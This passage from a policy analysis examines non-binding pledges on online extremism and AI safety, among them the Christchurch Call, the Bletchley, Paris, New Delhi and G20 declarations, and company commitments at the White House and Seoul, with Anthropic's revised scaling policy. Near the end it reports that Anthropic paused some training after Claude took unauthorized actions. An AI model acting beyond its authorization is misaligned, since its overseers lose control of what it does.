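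The drafters chose international human rights law as the standard instead of the more common "national law", which a government that jails its critics as extremists could easily satisfy. But international human rights law allows more restrictions on speech than the First Amendment does, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights even requires states to ban incitement to hatred. A measure could therefore comply with the Call and still be unconstitutional in the United States, which is probably why the Biden administration added its own statement.

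On one view, these clauses allowed governments with very different speech laws, and American companies, to accept the same text. Psaki's praise for them supports this. New Zealand also treated them as a condition of entry, describing the Call as open to governments and companies that can meet its commitments consistently with human rights law. But the clauses were not enough by themselves, because the text already included them when the United States refused to endorse it.

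Critics think the wording makes the pledge nearly impossible to test. *Christchurch terrorist attack and Christchurch Call*, a working paper from Victoria University of Wellington, points out that nobody could "eliminate" terrorist and violent extremist content without draconian censorship, which the Call also rules out. The Call does not define that content either. Governments can cite freedom of expression to defend doing very little, or the goal of elimination to defend removing too much. The Internet Governance Project's *Our Statement on the Christchurch Process* (2019) objects to the whole arrangement as a way for states to press private companies to restrict speech. Psaki's wording does not clearly answer that objection, since persuasion alone does not violate the First Amendment.

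The criticism that the pledges can't be tested is fair for most of the governments' promises but not for the companies'. An outsider can check whether a platform publishes removal figures or has an appeals process. Even the governments' promises are specific enough that someone can ask what each signatory has done about them.

### The evaluations that nobody published

The governments of New Zealand and France consulted supporters of the Christchurch Call about a year and a half after its launch. The summary of *Christchurch Call community consultation* describes it as a snapshot of the measures supporters had taken and their perceptions of how well the initiative worked. Because it relied on what supporters contributed, it could not serve as an independent audit.

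A more demanding review came from the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a group of more than fifty civil society organisations and individuals that advises on the commitments. Its members surveyed signatories, did their own desk research, and wrote reports on how well individual governments were complying. When the governments saw the finished reports, senior officials who had not taken part in the evaluation objected. The Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023), a statement by one dissenting member, describes a warning that if the network published the reports, some countries would refuse to deal with it and relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". Most members voted not to publish.

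The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, left the network over this in November 2023. Its founder, Milton Mueller, said in Newstalk ZB's *'We weren't encouraged to criticise'* (2024) that India was not honouring its commitments and hardly seemed to have an official policy of following the Call. This is one side's account of a private dispute, but if it is accurate, the reviewers found the promises clear enough to judge, and the obstacle was that governments did not want the judgments made public.

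The Call has no withdrawal clause, so the project chose its own way to leave. It gave a date and asked to have its name removed from the membership list, neither of which the Call requires of governments.

Howell (2024), in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, credits most of the real gains to the platforms. Google, for example, built a tool for smaller sites that the Call promoted, and Howell thinks the platforms would very likely have made such improvements anyway. Howell's other evidence is weaker because it concerns a protester's video of setting himself on fire outside the Israeli embassy in Washington, which is shocking but not obviously terrorist content. The shared crisis procedures are a better argument for the Call. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call*, three protocols for linking governments and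 companies after an attack were working within about a year, and none had existed in March 2019.

### The Call in 2025 and 2026

A charity now runs the Call. *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* announced the Christchurch Call Foundation in May 2024, based in Wellington with Ardern as its patron. New Zealand's public funding ended on 30 June that year. The foundation relies on donors such as the Hewlett Foundation, which gave it $1 million for the two years from September 2024. At the handover the founders counted 56 governments and 19 online service providers as members, compared with 55 governments and 10 providers in May 2021.

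The foundation still exists to help carry out the original 25 commitments, one of its advisers, Mackenzie Rice, told The Wayfinder in November 2026 for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* It has added work on violent misogyny, algorithms and AI, including a test of how 11 chatbots respond to users with extremist grievances. The industry forum that the companies promised to expand is now an independent organisation with 44 member companies, according to GIFCT (2026). But in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026), the foundation's chief executive, warns that many forums in this field are strained and that some struggle to keep their participants.

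The American position is now uncertain. On returning to office in January 2025, Trump ordered federal officials not to take part in any conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge Americans' speech, which is close to Psaki's reservation. A year later he directed the government to leave 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which the Call's preamble mentions, but it does not list the Call. This omission is weak evidence that the United States still supports the Call, because the review behind the list was meant to cover treaties and intergovernmental organisations, and the Call is neither. But the list does include another voluntary pledge,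 on carbon-free energy, so the administration could have added the Call despite its form.

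## Declarations by governments on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 governments have held summits on artificial intelligence, and most have ended with a joint declaration. In the Christchurch Call, companies made the most specific promises, but only governments and international organisations signed the AI declarations. The signatories' legal systems differ widely. The European Union has had a general law on AI since 2024. In the United States much of the new AI law comes from the states, and the federal government cannot simply order them to stop legislating.

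### Bletchley, 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. In the first paragraph, the signatories affirmed that AI "should be" safe (AI Safety Summit, 2023). They also agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The most important passage for safety in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* is about companies. The governments "affirm" that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making it safe, and "encourage" them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. This responsibility belonged to companies, none of which signed, so no signatory would have broken its word if a developer had tested nothing.

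The governments resolved to cooperate on research and to work on policies suited to the risks. They accepted that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a qualification that appeared again in 2026. Their easiest pledge to check was to meet again in 2024. They did so in Seoul, where AI companies made pledges of their own.

### The Paris statement and the two refusals

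Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris that February. Much of it describes things already done, and such descriptions, even if false, cannot be broken the way a pledge can. For example, the participants "have identified priorities", and the founding members of a platform for public-interest AI "have launched" it. Elsewhere the signatories "recognize" or "underline" points, or take note of them.

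Two passages in the Paris statement do promise future action. In one, the signatories "will keep addressing" the risks AI poses to "information integrity", a promise a government would break only by stopping altogether. In the other, they reaffirm a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. That commitment can be checked, and the UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025. But UN members had already agreed to do so in 2024, so the Paris statement added little.

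The United States and Britain declined to sign. Reuters reported that the Americans gave no immediate reason, while a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would join only initiatives in its national interest. The British government also complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The reasons on record are all political. Neither government cited a legal limit, and it is hard to see which one they could have cited. The most likely candidate is "information integrity", because an American official who fights false information may end up pressing platforms to remove lawful speech. Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that American AI would not become a tool of censorship, but he presented this as policy, not as a constitutional obstacle. Most of his speech warned against excessive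 regulation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser recalled the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

The European Union signed the Paris statement, but the European Commission first needed approval from the Council, which represents the member states. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice had annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding text with Switzerland because the Commission had not first obtained that approval. *End of Written Procedure* (Council of the European Union, 2025) records that the Council opened a written vote on the Paris statement on 5 February 2025 and that every delegation had voted in favour by the following evening. Italy added a reservation to the minutes, saying it would decide later whether to join the public-interest platform because there was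 not yet enough detail about it.

### New Delhi, 2026

A year later, 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. They included Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and, this time, the United States and Britain.

The New Delhi Declaration commits its signatories to very little. The governments "take note of" seven initiatives, including a charter on access to AI and a playbook on workforce training, and "recognize" several more. Signing the declaration is enough to fulfill a promise to take note of a charter. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The firmest undertaking is to "work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", which a signatory could breach only by refusing to talk.

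The declaration from the 2026 India AI Impact Summit does not contain the word "safety", which was in the name of the Bletchley summit. Its paragraph on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that MeriTalk considered close to the Trump administration's own position. At the same summit, the American delegation called for firmly rejecting attempts at global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The delegation could still endorse the declaration because it does not set up any global governance.

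The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration but signed the New Delhi one under the same president, after the text had changed. This supports the view that the refusal was about the content of the declaration rather than a legal obstacle. By contrast, when the United States joined the Christchurch Call in 2021, the president had changed but the text had not.

None of these declarations has a withdrawal clause. The United States has never said that it has left the Bletchley Declaration, which it signed in 2023. But it refused to sign the Paris statement, which commended the Bletchley summit, and in June 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is unclear whether it still considers itself committed to the Bletchley Declaration.

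### What the G20 ministers endorsed at Chapel Hill

The G20 is a forum of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. Its ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, with the United States as chair, and agreed on a six-part statement. The documents attached to it include the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies and the AI Prosperity Compact, which are largely unrelated.

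*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) contains 24 aims on funding research, bringing inventions to market and getting people to use them. The ministers "support" the Principles, and every aim follows the words "We aim to". The document covers emerging technologies in general and never mentions artificial intelligence, although news reports described it as a set of guidelines on AI.

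*The AI Prosperity Compact* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) deals with workers' skills and is a short form for organisations, not governments, to sign. The organisation fills in its name and "pledges to put workers at the heart" of the change that AI brings, and to invest in training "on a voluntary basis". G20 ministers adopted a separate list of nine "AI Prosperity Objectives", such as expanding apprenticeships and teaching AI literacy, which they "will seek to" pursue. The final paragraph of that list leaves it to companies, universities and research institutions to support the Objectives through the Compact (G20, 2026).

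The Compact lets companies take part without becoming parties to an agreement between governments. In the main statement, the ministers promise only to "utilize" it through voluntary partnerships. The form companies sign doesn't specify an amount of money, a number of trainees or a date. A company could therefore sign it, lay off half its staff, run one training course for the rest and still claim to have met its pledge.

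The G20's endorsement of these texts was also not quite unanimous, since South Africa, a member, was almost certainly absent. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), and China and Russia were among them. But the United States had denied South Africa accreditation in April, and Bizcommunity's *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026) predicted that this would keep it out for the rest of the year. Three weeks after Chapel Hill, the South African foreign minister complained that other members had not spoken up about the exclusion, according to SABC News' *Lamola criticises G20 silence over SA's exclusion from US meetings* (2026).

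The declaration opens with "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill" and has no list of signatories. South Africa had used similar wording when it hosted the leaders' summit in November 2025, which the United States boycotted. The leaders called themselves those "who gather in Johannesburg", which Daily Maverick (2025) explained was meant to show that only the governments present had agreed.

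### The missing line about regulators

Before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). After the meeting, Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* (Bloomberg) reported that the Principles call on governments to avoid creating such bodies. The published text contains no such call. It mentions regulators once, where the ministers aim to engage closely with them and give them flexibility. Perhaps the Bloomberg article drew on a briefing or an earlier draft.

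EU members could not have kept a promise to do without AI regulators. Under Article 70 of the EU AI Act, each member state must establish or designate at least one authority to supervise the market for AI systems, and at least one to approve the bodies that test them. A government may give these jobs to an existing agency instead of creating a new one. The EU also created an AI Office and a European AI Board. The Act applies directly in France, Germany and Italy, the three EU countries that belong to the G20, and overrides conflicting national laws. Their ministers cannot change it at a conference, because only the European Parliament and the Council, acting together on a proposal from the Commission, can amend it.

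This was a practical problem because the G20 endorsement came only weeks after EU enforcement began, as Nair points out in *G20 Endorses US Deregulatory AI Framework in Carolina Principles*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that make general-purpose AI models.

The conflict is smaller in the text than in the press reports, as a comparison with the AI Act shows.

| Subject | Wording of the Carolina Principles | Why the EU could accept it |
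|---|---|---|
| New regulators | None | There is nothing to contradict |
| Rules sector by sector | Apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" | It may think a general law more appropriate for AI |
| New laws | Focus them on what existing law "cannot adequately address" | The Commission has always defended the AI Act on the ground that existing law was insufficient |
| Cost of delay | "Consider the opportunity cost" of slower adoption | It can weigh the cost and decide to accept it |

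Two more general phrases protect every member. In the Principles, the ministers recognise "each member's respective legal frameworks", and in the main G20 statement they aim to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the Principles. The statement also uses European vocabulary, including "risk-based" approaches, which is how the EU describes its law, and "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI, which appear in the AI Act's definition of its purpose in Article 1.

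The silence about regulators may also have suited the Americans. Axios reported that the administration was still debating whether to create an AI body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. An explicit promise not to create regulators would have been awkward for the host if it had then created one.

### What Washington could not promise for the states

The same difficulty exists in federal countries, where a national minister may sign a text on subjects that states or provinces control. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. That December, New York enacted the RAISE Act, which creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee such companies. New York had therefore already decided to create an AI regulator when American officials urged other countries not to.

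President Trump had no power to promise that the states would stop regulating AI. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some federal money. These measures put pressure on states but do not repeal their laws. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. Congress has to regulate companies itself and let the federal rule displace the state one.

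Signing a treaty would not automatically have solved the problem, and a non-binding text agreed by ministers has far less force than a treaty. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to reconsider the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international duty to obey the ruling, but held that the president could not impose it on Texas without Congress.

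The Principles avoid the issue by stating what is needed without promising it. The ministers write that achieving the benefits of technology "will require all levels of government" to adopt policies that encourage innovation, but nobody undertakes that California will do so. The phrase about "respective legal frameworks" covers the rest, since a federal constitution is plainly one of them.

Canada needed the same flexibility. In 1937 its highest court of appeal, then in London, ruled that the federal government may sign treaties on matters under provincial jurisdiction, but that only the provinces can carry them out. Quebec already has rules on automated decisions. IANS quotes Kratsios as saying that the Principles can work "within any legal system", which is true largely because they do not require countries to change their laws.

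### Are such texts worth signing?

Few defenders of these declarations claim they are binding. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, repeats a diplomat's description of the G20 as a "ginger group", meant to push bodies such as the UN and the World Trade Organization to make their own decisions.

The best evidence that these declarations are useful is the shared vocabulary they have produced. In 2019 the G20 adopted a set of AI principles drawn from a non-binding recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The ministers at Chapel Hill acknowledged those principles. The recommendation also defines an AI system. OECD members revised that definition in 2023, and the EU followed the revised version closely in the AI Act, so wording from a non-binding text now helps determine which companies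 can be fined. The Bletchley Declaration may have done something similar by giving governments an agreed description of frontier AI, although companies were already using the term.

Wide membership is a weaker argument for non-binding declarations. The number of countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 87 in New Delhi, while governments promised less. Some of that growth came from wider invitations, since Bletchley was deliberately small. Still, the United States signed again only after most of what it disliked had been dropped from the text. If Raustiala is right that negotiators trade legal form against substance, these governments did badly, because they gave up legal force and got little substance in return.

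The main objection is that almost nothing can be verified. A government can satisfy the line about opportunity cost merely by considering it. The G7 Research Group publishes report cards on whether governments carry out their G7 and G20 commitments, and in 2015 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, was pleased to quote her country's score of 87%. That method could work for a few of the Principles, such as the aim to provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. But the AI Act already requires each EU member state to have one for AI, so a good mark for Germany would not show that the G20 had changed anything.

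Vague wording lets governments describe the same agreement differently. Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters that Kratsios told delegates the signatories had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI. In the published text, governments are only asked to focus new regulation on gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, spoke about preparing together for risks such as attacks by rogue AI models, and told Eastland that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries".

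The United States has been using tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease its digital rules, and it can now say that the EU agreed to a lighter approach. As Schachter observed, a political commitment gives other governments standing to complain. The EU would point to the words "where appropriate", and since no body exists to interpret the Principles, the outcome would depend on which side had more leverage.

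### The leaders' summit

Eastland reported that the Principles would go to the G20 leaders for formal adoption in December. As of 5 December 2026, the leaders have not yet met or adopted them. Trump is due to host the leaders at his golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026), a Greek report published on 4 December, says 34 countries are expected, including guests. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) lists Poland among the invitees, but not South Africa.

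If presidents and prime ministers adopted the Principles, they would carry more political weight but would still not be binding. South Africa expects to return to the G20 when Britain takes over the presidency for 2027. By then, the group may have adopted principles that South Africa had no part in drafting.

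## Safety pledges by AI companies to governments, 2023 and 2024

The governments at Bletchley encouraged AI developers to be open about dangerous capabilities, but no developer signed their declaration. The companies made their promises in separate texts, two of which became the models for later pledges. The White House obtained the first, a set of voluntary commitments, in July 2023. The British and South Korean governments announced the second, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In both, only the companies make promises, and neither text gives the governments a way to enforce them.

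### The White House commitments

Seven American companies were the first to sign the White House's AI safety commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. Congress had passed no law requiring any of them to test their models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, which would need new laws.

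The companies make eight commitments. They promise to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to work towards sharing information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They also promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to report publicly what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments are to research harms to society and to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

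The pledges vary in strength. The companies "commit to publish reports" on significant new models, and anyone can check whether they do. They "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which most of them would want to do anyway. They only "commit generally" on privacy and the protection of children. The red-teaming promise covers "all major public releases", so a company could skip the tests for a model it used only internally.

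Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the frontier moves with time, these commitments never cover the models of a company that stays slightly behind its rivals. Most of the companies that signed in September had little prospect of overtaking GPT-4. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) uses a different benchmark, the most advanced model of "the company making the commitment".

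The September version also adds saving clauses to particular pledges. Companies will do their red-teaming and share information "consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", whereas the July version had only a general statement that the commitments were "consistent with existing laws and regulations". Several of the new signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, hold data belonging to the organisations that buy their software, so they could hardly promise to show everything to outside testers.

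In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This is more guidance on duration than the Declaration by United Nations offered in 1942, but it leaves open whose regulations count. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act and California's law have replaced some of its commitments, though probably not all eight. Nobody is responsible for declaring that the condition has been met.

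### What changed in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul text on 21 May 2024. They included Zhipu from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and most of the large American developers (UK Government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. The text has no procedure for joining, so the British government added their names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

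The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents.

| Feature | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main verbs | "commit to", "agree to", "will" | "undertake", "will", "commit not to" |
| Models covered | Those "more powerful than" the frontier | Those that "match or exceed" the most advanced |
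| Stage covered | Mostly public release | Development and deployment |
| Main qualification | "Consistent with existing laws" | "As appropriate"; limits on disclosing risky or commercially sensitive details |
| Duration | Until regulation covers the same issues | Nothing |
| Leaving | Nothing | Nothing |

Unlike the July 2023 text, the Seoul text covers models that only match the best existing one. The Seoul companies also promised that, by the next summit, in France, they would publish a safety framework setting out how they would handle severe risks.

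Like the Charter and most declarations, the Seoul text does not mention withdrawal. Its closest provision is that, given "the evolving state of the science", the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to three broad outcomes "may evolve in the future", and that the companies will publish their reasons. The outcomes are effective risk management, accountability and suitable openness with outsiders. Most of the specific promises are in the eight numbered paragraphs. The exceptions are a list of current best practices, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights, and the promise to publish a framework. Read literally, the provision lets a company rewrite anything in the numbered paragraphs if it explains itself in public. The drafters may have meant only that testing methods would improve, but a signatory that can revise most of its promises this way has little reason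 to leave.

### The promise not to build

The strongest pledge is in Paragraph IV, where the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

Paragraph IV depends on the two before it. A company first sets a threshold, the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. For example, it might decide that a model must not give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It then works out which safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, would keep the risk below that threshold, and assesses whether they are enough. If they cannot be made sufficient, the company must stop.

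Each company sets its own threshold. It should do so "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company has to approve the threshold. The company also runs or commissions the tests and judges whether its safeguards work. It must explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of intolerable situations, and outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has exceeded the threshold. But the text sets no minimum standard for thresholds, so a company that set its own very high could keep the promise without ever delaying a model.

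Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, welcomed the pledge to halt dangerous models but said in the UK Government's announcement that regulation would have to accompany it. Beth Barnes, who leads the research organisation METR, praised the companies for agreeing to set "red lines", although they had agreed only that each would set one and not where it should be.

The Seoul text avoids a legal problem by letting each company set its own threshold. A company is generally free to hold back its own product, but sixteen rivals that agreed on a common threshold and promised one another to stop there might have broken US antitrust law. Under the Seoul text, the companies promise one another nothing, and no company's duty depends on what another does. Each signatory also has the power to keep its pledge because it decides which models it trains, unlike a president who needs the Senate's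 consent.

A company that stops has no assurance that its competitors will stop too. This did not matter while no model came near any company's threshold.

### How companies scored against the 2023 commitments

The White House commitments include no monitoring, so outside researchers checked whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with the whole team. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

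The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than a year to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first companies to sign were those whose practices already fit the commitments. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that signing changed anything.

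Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which does not match its scores for individual companies.) They scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, partly because companies without models that generate sound or images passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

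These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company could guard its model weights perfectly and still score zero if it published nothing about it, yet only one of the eight commitments requires public reporting. The scoring was also generous at times. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should be specific, suited to each kind of company, and publicly verifiable. They add that the commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

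### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a safety framework was easier to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, all of them Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some were slow to publish, and when METR compiled an earlier list, xAI had only a draft framework and Nvidia had none.

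That leaves eight of the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and some of the eight might answer that they had none, but then it is unclear why they signed.

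Some of what companies had volunteered in the frameworks became compulsory, which is rare for non-binding pledges. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The laws are weaker, however, on the central point of what would make a developer stop. California's, for instance, still leaves that decision to the developer.

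### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If the company could not put these in place in time, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

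Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI found in a footnote and call an "escape clause". At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, which took effect in October 2024, five months after Anthropic signed the Seoul text, allowed it to do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

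On 24 February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to stop theft by most states is now one of those recommendations. In return, the company promised a public list of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

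Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The policy adds that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the least careful developers would set the pace. An executive told Time, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

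The argument about competitors is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had rivals. The company also conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It was candid in giving up the promise, but it did so before keeping it had delayed a single model.

In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, but he thinks the company "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on and made future coordination between companies and governments harder. In a second post he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

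Williams and Freund began with a similar view but softened it. They fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer the open retreat because keeping the pledge and then invoking the exception would have tempted the company to understate the extra danger from its own models. They also point out that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

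The new policy has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a comparably powerful model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match them and delay its own work until it has done so. This goes further than the Seoul commitments towards solving the problem of rivals, although no rival has to agree to anything. But one secretive competitor is enough to leave the condition unmet, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has been met.

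### Leaving without leaving

The new policy does not mention Seoul, and it is unclear whether Anthropic still keeps that pledge. The policy allows the company to go ahead when the risk from AI across the industry is high, partly on the ground that its own models add little to that risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve. This permission is hard to reconcile with a commitment not to develop a model whose risks exceed a threshold.

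Anthropic could defend itself in two ways. It could define its threshold by the risk its models add to what others already impose, because the Seoul text lets companies take "other relevant risk factors" into account. Or it could rely on the sentence about evolving approaches, since it published its reasons at length. The second defence is only partly convincing, because that sentence refers to the state of the science, which explains the ambiguous thresholds but not the argument about competitors. No institution exists to decide whether Anthropic has revised its approach, broken its word, or in effect left. A court might hold a company liable for misleading the public, but neither text makes a broken promise unlawful in itself.

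Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for it propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new version with a list of differences. Outsiders therefore get a date and an explanation, which is more than the Seoul text provides when a signatory wants to leave. But Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, as it did in February, so a government or rival that had relied on the pledge would have had no time to respond. A sentence in the Seoul text asking signatories to give the host governments a few months' notice, like the notice clauses in many non-binding memoranda, would have helped.

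Openness also attracts criticism. Anthropic faced weeks of it after explaining its change, while the six companies that METR listed as having no framework received far less attention. The British government's page shows signatories added in 2025 but none removed. The easiest way for a company to abandon its pledge is therefore to stay on the list and do nothing.

Anthropic still paused some training after giving up the pledge. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to do so whenever it thought fit. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next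 model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) instead describes a pause in general releases, which would not by itself stop training.

The closest current equivalent to the old pledge is a parenthetical remark in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He says he believes safe AI is possible and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he names no threshold or test. He also wants lawmakers to limit the use of AI to build its own successors. Nolan reports that Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will try the rule on itself with a wait of 14 days.

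## The September 2026 calls to slow AI development together

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it argued that a company that stops alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. By summer, people inside several AI companies were asking for a way to slow down together. A joint slowdown would address that concern, but it raises the antitrust problem that the Seoul text avoided by letting each company set its own threshold.

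### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces their successors. More than 1,200 people signed the statement (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

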